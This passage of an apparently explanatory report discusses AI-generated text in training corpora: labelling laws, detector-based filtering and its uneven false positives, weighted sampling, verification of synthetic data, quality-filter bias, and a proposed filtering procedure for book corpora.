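| European Union | August 2, 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market | Yes | A machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable |
| China | September 1, 2025 | Yes | A visible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
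| California | August 2, 2026 | No, only images, video and audio | A hidden disclosure, with an optional visible one |

In Europe, Article 50 of the AI Act places the duty on the company that provides the AI system. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote, so, like Amazon's rule, it leaves out much AI-edited text. People and organizations that publish generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most newspapers that use a model under an editor's supervision can therefore publish without a visible label.

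China's rules also require platforms where people post to check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell readers when content is, or may be, generated. Users must declare generated content that they post. A user can ask an AI company for output without the visible label, but the user then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

A corpus builder could read some of the marks that laws require on generated content. China's visible labels are the easiest to detect, because a simple search can find the words "generated by AI" in a raw page if it runs before the extractor removes them. China's hidden labels are lost when someone copies the text out of the file. The European rule requires marks that work across different systems as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe one technique, so a corpus builder may need a different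 tool for each company's marks. California's law does not help identify generated text.

None of these laws can stop someone who runs an open model at home from switching off the watermark, and they do not cover text that is already online. The pages that models generated between late 2022 and the start of these rules will stay unmarked in the old crawls, so a developer who wants to find them has to judge them by their wording.

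## Filtering and checking text before training

When generated text is unmarked, a developer can run a detector that judges text by its wording and delete whatever it flags. On a recent crawl, this removes most of the generated text and little human text overall, but it can remove much of one kind of human writing. Researchers have also tried training less often on text that may be generated, checking whether generated text is correct, and changing how the model learns from it. They have tested nearly all of these methods only on small models.

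### What deletion achieves

Suppose a corpus contains one million documents, 24 percent of them generated, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent:

| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated documents | 240,000 | 216,000 | 24,000 |
| Human documents | 760,000 | 7,600 | 752,400 |
| Generated share | 24% | – | 3.1% |

In the linear regression from *Strong Model Collapse*, the lasting error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so this filter would cut that error to about a sixtieth. A developer more concerned about losing human text can raise the threshold for deletion. At a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, the filter deletes only 760 human documents, but 11.2 percent of the remaining documents are generated.

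Detectors don't spread their errors evenly, so a filter that wrongly removes only 1 percent of human documents can still remove most of one kind. Suppose 10,000 of the human documents are mechanics' repair notes in short, formulaic sentences, and 6,000 of the 7,600 false positives fall on them. Overall specificity is still 99 percent, but the corpus has lost 60 percent of its repair notes. If three notes explain the same unusual fault and the errors are independent, the filter has a 22 percent chance of deleting all three. With evenly spread errors, that chance would be one in a million.

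A detector's error rate can vary widely between kinds of writing. For example, open Pangram's false-positive rate was about six times as high on pages that mixed English with another language as on English-only pages. An overall specificity figure does not show this difference, so a developer has to measure specificity separately for each kind of writing.

The 24,000 generated documents that remain are the ones that are hardest to identify with this detector, such as imitations of a particular author or text from models newer than the detector, so running the same filter again would remove none of them.

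### Training on doubtful text less often

Deletion treats a text just above the threshold like one with the highest possible score, although the first is much more likely to be human. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used the score to decide how often a model trains on each text. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a text is generated, the text gets a weight proportional to

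(1 − q)^b

They drew training texts at random according to these weights and allowed each text to appear up to ten times. With b = 1, a text scored 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one scored 0.9, and a repair note mistakenly scored 0.8 would still get a fifth of the weight of a text scored zero. A larger b widens these gaps.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia text, then ran nine more generations of training. People had written a third to a half of the texts in each training pool. The detector for generated text classified 94.8 percent of its test texts correctly, but only 86.1 percent when the subjects and the generating model were new to it.

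In eleven of twelve comparisons, the last model's perplexity was 1.5 to 7.4 percent lower with weighted sampling than with training on the whole pool, and in the twelfth it was 25.7 percent lower. The variety of word sequences rose by 6 to 20 percent for SmolLM2 and changed by less than 5 percent for GPT-2.

When half the pool was human text, weighted sampling even did better than using a perfect detector to delete every generated text. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen generated text has value. But their method drew 1.5 texts for every text in the pool, so their model apparently trained on three times as many examples as the model that saw only human text, and this longer training could explain some of the advantage. They didn't pretrain any model from scratch.

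### Scoring a whole collection

A developer often has to decide about a collection, such as everything from one publisher, and can then pool evidence from many documents. SynthSentry, the scoring method of Myakala and colleagues, does this with three statistics. The first is the variety of words. The second is how steeply frequency falls from common word sequences to rare ones. The third is how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is, since they tend to agree more on generated text. The score is the collection's distance from old human text:

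s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the collection's three statistics, μ holds their averages in old human text, and Σ describes how much they vary in that text and how they vary together. If vocabulary differs a lot among old human texts, an unusual vocabulary adds little to the score. The method needs no examples of generated text.

The researchers tested the score on unfamiliar generators by removing any model in the trio that was related to the generator. The score then ranked a random generated document above a random human one 82 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the generator. For one model family, removing the related model lowered the figure from 97 to 89 percent. But each test used only 12 documents of each kind, so one misranked document could change a run's result by up to 8 points. The generators also had at most 135 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence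 about text from current models.

The same paper has a more useful result about false positives. The researchers set a threshold to flag 5 percent of human text, using the same 15 human documents they had used for the averages, but the detector flagged 21 percent of the human legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. When they instead set the threshold with 100 separate documents of the same kind as the text being checked, it flagged between 4.4 and 6.7 percent in all six kinds of writing. Most of these documents came from templates, so real ones will vary more. Still, any detector can use a separate threshold for each kind of writing, and this would reduce false positives among the repair notes if the developer had enough old ones.

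Deleting too much is also a risk. The researchers put eight documents containing invented facts into a small corpus that was 70 percent generated, then deleted the highest-scoring parts first. They lost none of the eight until they had deleted 75 percent of the corpus, more than its generated share. At that point, they had lost two in one version and three in the other.

The method could be too slow to use on large corpora. On a single processor core, without optimization, the three models took about 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, a corpus of FineWeb's size would take at least 55 million hours. Running the models only on parts that the two faster statistics left in doubt cut the computing time by 62 percent, and graphics processors would probably cut it much further.

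### Checking whether generated text is correct

Some researchers have argued that developers should check generated text and keep what is correct, instead of trying to remove it all. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. The model often generated a correct answer but ranked a wrong one higher. Its first answer was correct to within 1 percent for 20 percent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60 percent of the matrices, but the answer it rated most probable was correct for only 19 percent.

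Researchers trained new models to predict eigenvalues, using up to 10 million answers generated by an earlier model. Models trained on unchecked answers did worse than the earlier model. When a program compared the answers with the correct eigenvalues and removed the wrong ones, accuracy nearly doubled.

An imperfect checker can also work. Suppose the generator is wrong a share p of the time, and the checker keeps a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking if (1 − p) × r is greater than p × w, which means

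p < r / (r + w)

For a simple two-way classification with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that the next model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below a certain limit and always wrong if it is above it. With no checker, right and wrong answers are kept at the same rate, and the limit is 50 percent. If a checker keeps 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, the limit rises to 75 percent.

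Ordinary prose is harder to check. In one experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept the one-eighth that overlapped most with human-written summaries. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the human summaries. Llama 3 was a better summarizer than Llama 2, but training on the summaries it selected worked only about as well as training on a random selection. Llama 2 was better at selecting from its own summaries. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model is a better judge, and they have no correct version of each web page to compare it with.

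Later work found that the benefits of checking may not last. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in linear regression, an outside checker improves the model early on but eventually pulls it towards the checker's "knowledge center", so the model ends up with the checker's errors. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that, on math problems, performance rose and then fell over repeated rounds when the amount of checked data per round stayed constant, but held up better when the amount grew.

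A checker with narrow knowledge can also reduce variety. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that keeps only generated records that resemble those of its own patients, and so discards good records of conditions it rarely sees. They prove that, for data following a bell curve, such selection shrinks the spread to zero even when all the old data stays in the corpus. Their experiments used three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, three standard selection methods produced less variety than random choice, but on pictures of faces all three produced more. Combining reference data from ten holders, without sharing the originals, gave more variety than random choice on all three image sets.

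### Changing how the model learns

*ForTIFAI* changes the training loss instead of filtering the corpus. A model usually gives high probabilities to the tokens in its own text, so the loss excludes every token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which should help preserve the tail of the distribution. The method needs no detector and almost no extra computation.

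The researchers fine-tuned two models of about 1 billion parameters in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100 percent to about a sixth. They tested factual knowledge by checking whether the model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would be right half the time.

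The paper bases its claim that models tolerate 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse on this test. The Llama model's accuracy on the oldest batch of text fell below 75 percent between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after about three rewritings with the new loss. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7 times instead. Both figures depend on treating 75 percent accuracy as the point of failure.

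Part of the new loss's benefit is unrelated to generated text. On Wikipedia text, the loss raised the Llama model's average score on three tests by 1.9 percentage points before any generated text entered the corpus, and by 1.7 points in the last stage. It seems to be a slightly better way to fine-tune these models in general.

Sumit and colleagues tried the same loss in their five rounds of trivia questions. It stopped most of the growth in overconfidence but left accuracy at 56.8 percent, compared with 56.7 percent under ordinary training. Replacing half of the generated answers with correct reference answers gave 56.9 percent accuracy and made the model severely underconfident. In a single run, keeping only the model's most confident answers made overconfidence worse.

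*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss, computed on text that the model writes at a high temperature during training. This counteracts the narrowing that a low temperature causes. After 15 generations, the second loss cut GPT-2's perplexity from about 1,960 to 980, which is still too high for the model to be useful.

### Cheaper measures

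The simplest precaution is to keep old human text in every training mix. If half of the training tokens come from before 2023 and half from a crawl that is 24 percent generated, the generated share is 12 percent. Applying the filter from the first example to the new half lowers that share to about 1.5 percent. Developers already have the older text, and the loop experiments support keeping it more strongly than they support any other measure.

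Keeping old text doesn't fully protect against generated text written at a low temperature. Benati and colleagues trained a small language model on three old novels and kept all earlier text in the corpus. The model's loss hardly rose over the generations at a temperature of 1, but rose about 90 times faster at 0.7.

A developer can weight text by source without judging individual pages. Suppose 80 percent of a web corpus comes from .com sites, 10 percent from .org sites and 10 percent from .edu and .gov sites. Based on Visokay and colleagues' estimates for these groups, about 26 percent of the corpus is generated. If the developer reduces .com sites to 40 percent and raises the other two groups to 30 percent each, the generated share falls to 18 percent. But this also halves the weight of the roughly 70 percent of .com pages without generated text, including pages from hobby and trade sites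 with knowledge that universities don't publish.

Removing duplicate pages can increase the share of generated pages in a corpus. Suppose 100 human pages appear in each of four crawls, and 50 generated pages appear only in the latest. If the developer removes duplicates within each crawl, 11 percent of the remaining pages are generated. Removing duplicates across all four crawls leaves one copy of each human page and raises the share to 33 percent. Software that compares meaning instead of wording could also remove generated pages that reword one another, but it might reduce three descriptions of a rare fact to one. Myakala and colleagues recommend deduplicating before scoring a corpus, but have not tested how much of their signal would remain.

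Limiting the number of books a corpus includes from each author or publisher would mainly affect people who publish generated books in bulk, and few human novelists. The most productive quarter of the authors that Chakrabarty and colleagues followed wrote about 60 percent of the later books with substantial AI text, so a limit that excluded half of that quarter's books would remove about 30 percent of the books with substantial AI text. Authors could evade the limit by using more pen names. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on a training corpus.

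### How quality filters treat generated text

The available evidence suggests that common quality filters favor generated text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a large Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions on a scale that runs from 0 to 5:

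| Classifier | Original pages | Rewritten pages | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a pass mark of 3. The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu. A further test of that classifier covered 26 subject areas, including books and literature, and the rewritten pages scored higher in all of them.

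An extra 6 percent matters because so few pages pass the filter. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens. If about 9 percent of original pages pass and another 6 percent pass after a model rewrites them, rewriting makes pages about 1.7 times as likely to pass. If all generated pages had this advantage, a share of 24 percent before filtering would become about 35 percent afterwards. Pages generated from a one-line prompt may do better or worse than these careful rewrites.

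The bias comes partly from the Llama 3 ratings used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical documents.

*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the developers of the DCLM web corpus trained its filter using model-written instructions and answers as examples of good text and raw web pages as examples of bad text. According to *GneissWeb*, the good examples also included popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *GneissWeb*'s own filter also uses synthetic text as good examples. A classifier trained this way could easily learn to favor chatbot-style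 text.

None of these tests used ordinary generated pages from the web, so the size of the advantage in practice is unknown. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking either whether the content is correct or where it came from, because a filter that measures surface quality can't check either.

### Whether to remove generated text or bad text

Some researchers want to remove generated text, while others want to remove bad text, whether a person or a model wrote it. These positions are fairly close, since *Strong Model Collapse*, which advises dropping synthetic data when human data is plentiful, shares three authors with the paper that recommends checking synthetic data and keeping it. The best choice depends on whether anyone can check the text.

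Ten thousand generated articles about growing tomatoes could all be accurate and give the same five tips in the same order. A detector of generated text can remove most of them without losing much useful information, because people have written plenty about tomatoes. A quality filter keeps them all because each article is fine by itself. The harm comes from their number, so a developer who judges text only by its quality has to compare articles with one another to notice it.

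A badly spelled forum post by a retired mechanic might contain the only explanation online of why a certain pump fails in cold weather. A developer who removes generated text would keep the post unless the detector made a mistake, but a quality filter would probably reject it. A fact check may reject it too, because no second source exists and a model that has never seen the explanation can't confirm it. Anyone who wants to remove bad text should therefore require evidence that it is wrong or empty, rather than reject it for poor style or a lack of confirmation.

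Removing generated text can also fail when a chatbot has edited something a person wrote. If a mechanic writes an explanation and asks a chatbot to tidy it up before posting it, a detector may flag the post, and deleting it would lose the explanation. Giving the post less weight in training would be safer than deleting it, though the model may still not learn a fact that appears only once.

It is better to filter unlabelled prose by whether a model generated it than by how well it is written, provided the developer has plenty of human text and has measured how often each kind of human writing is wrongly flagged as generated. For code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, it is better to filter by correctness.

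### A procedure for a book corpus

A developer could combine these measures for books as follows. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps varies a lot.

1. **Record provenance before extracting the text.** Store the dates of first publication and of the edition, the author, the publisher, any declaration of AI use and any signature. No experiment has measured how much this improves a model.

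2. **Separate books from before 2023 and keep them in every training mix.** Don't run the detector on them except to measure its errors. A detector with 99 percent specificity would wrongly remove about 36,000 of the 3.56 million Amazon ebooks from 2020 to 2022. Researchers have tested keeping old text by pretraining models of up to 126 million parameters on children's stories and fine-tuning models of up to 27 billion on instructions, but not on books.

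3. **Merge editions of the same work.** Use the earliest text, and treat new introductions, notes and translations as new books. Developers deduplicate routinely, but no one seems to have tested how this affects generated text in a book corpus.

4. **Remove books whose authors or publishers declare them generated.** Such declarations are usually believable but rare. The effect on a model is untested.

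5. **Limit the number of new titles per author and publisher each year.** The publishing figures support this step, but no training experiment does.

6. **Run a detector on the full text of each newer book, with a separate threshold for each genre and language.** Set the thresholds with books from before 2023, and use the share of flagged passages instead of a single flag. Researchers have tested detectors on passages from novels. The evidence for separate thresholds comes from Myakala and colleagues' small test, mostly on template text.

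7. **Remove books that are mostly generated and reduce the weight of doubtful ones.** With 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, removing every flagged newer book would lower the generated share of Amazon's 2020–2025 ebooks from 25.9 to about 3.4 percent of titles. Drayson and colleagues tested reduced weights, but only by fine-tuning two small models on Wikipedia text.

8. **Check what the filter removed.** Read a sample from each genre, and count how often a list of rare names, terms and facts occurs before and after filtering. If one genre loses far more than the others, return to step 6 and adjust its threshold. The nearest test is the one with eight invented facts.

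9. **Train two small models, one on the filtered corpus and one on an unfiltered corpus of the same size.** Compare them on common facts, rare facts and the variety of their writing. No published study has done this for books.
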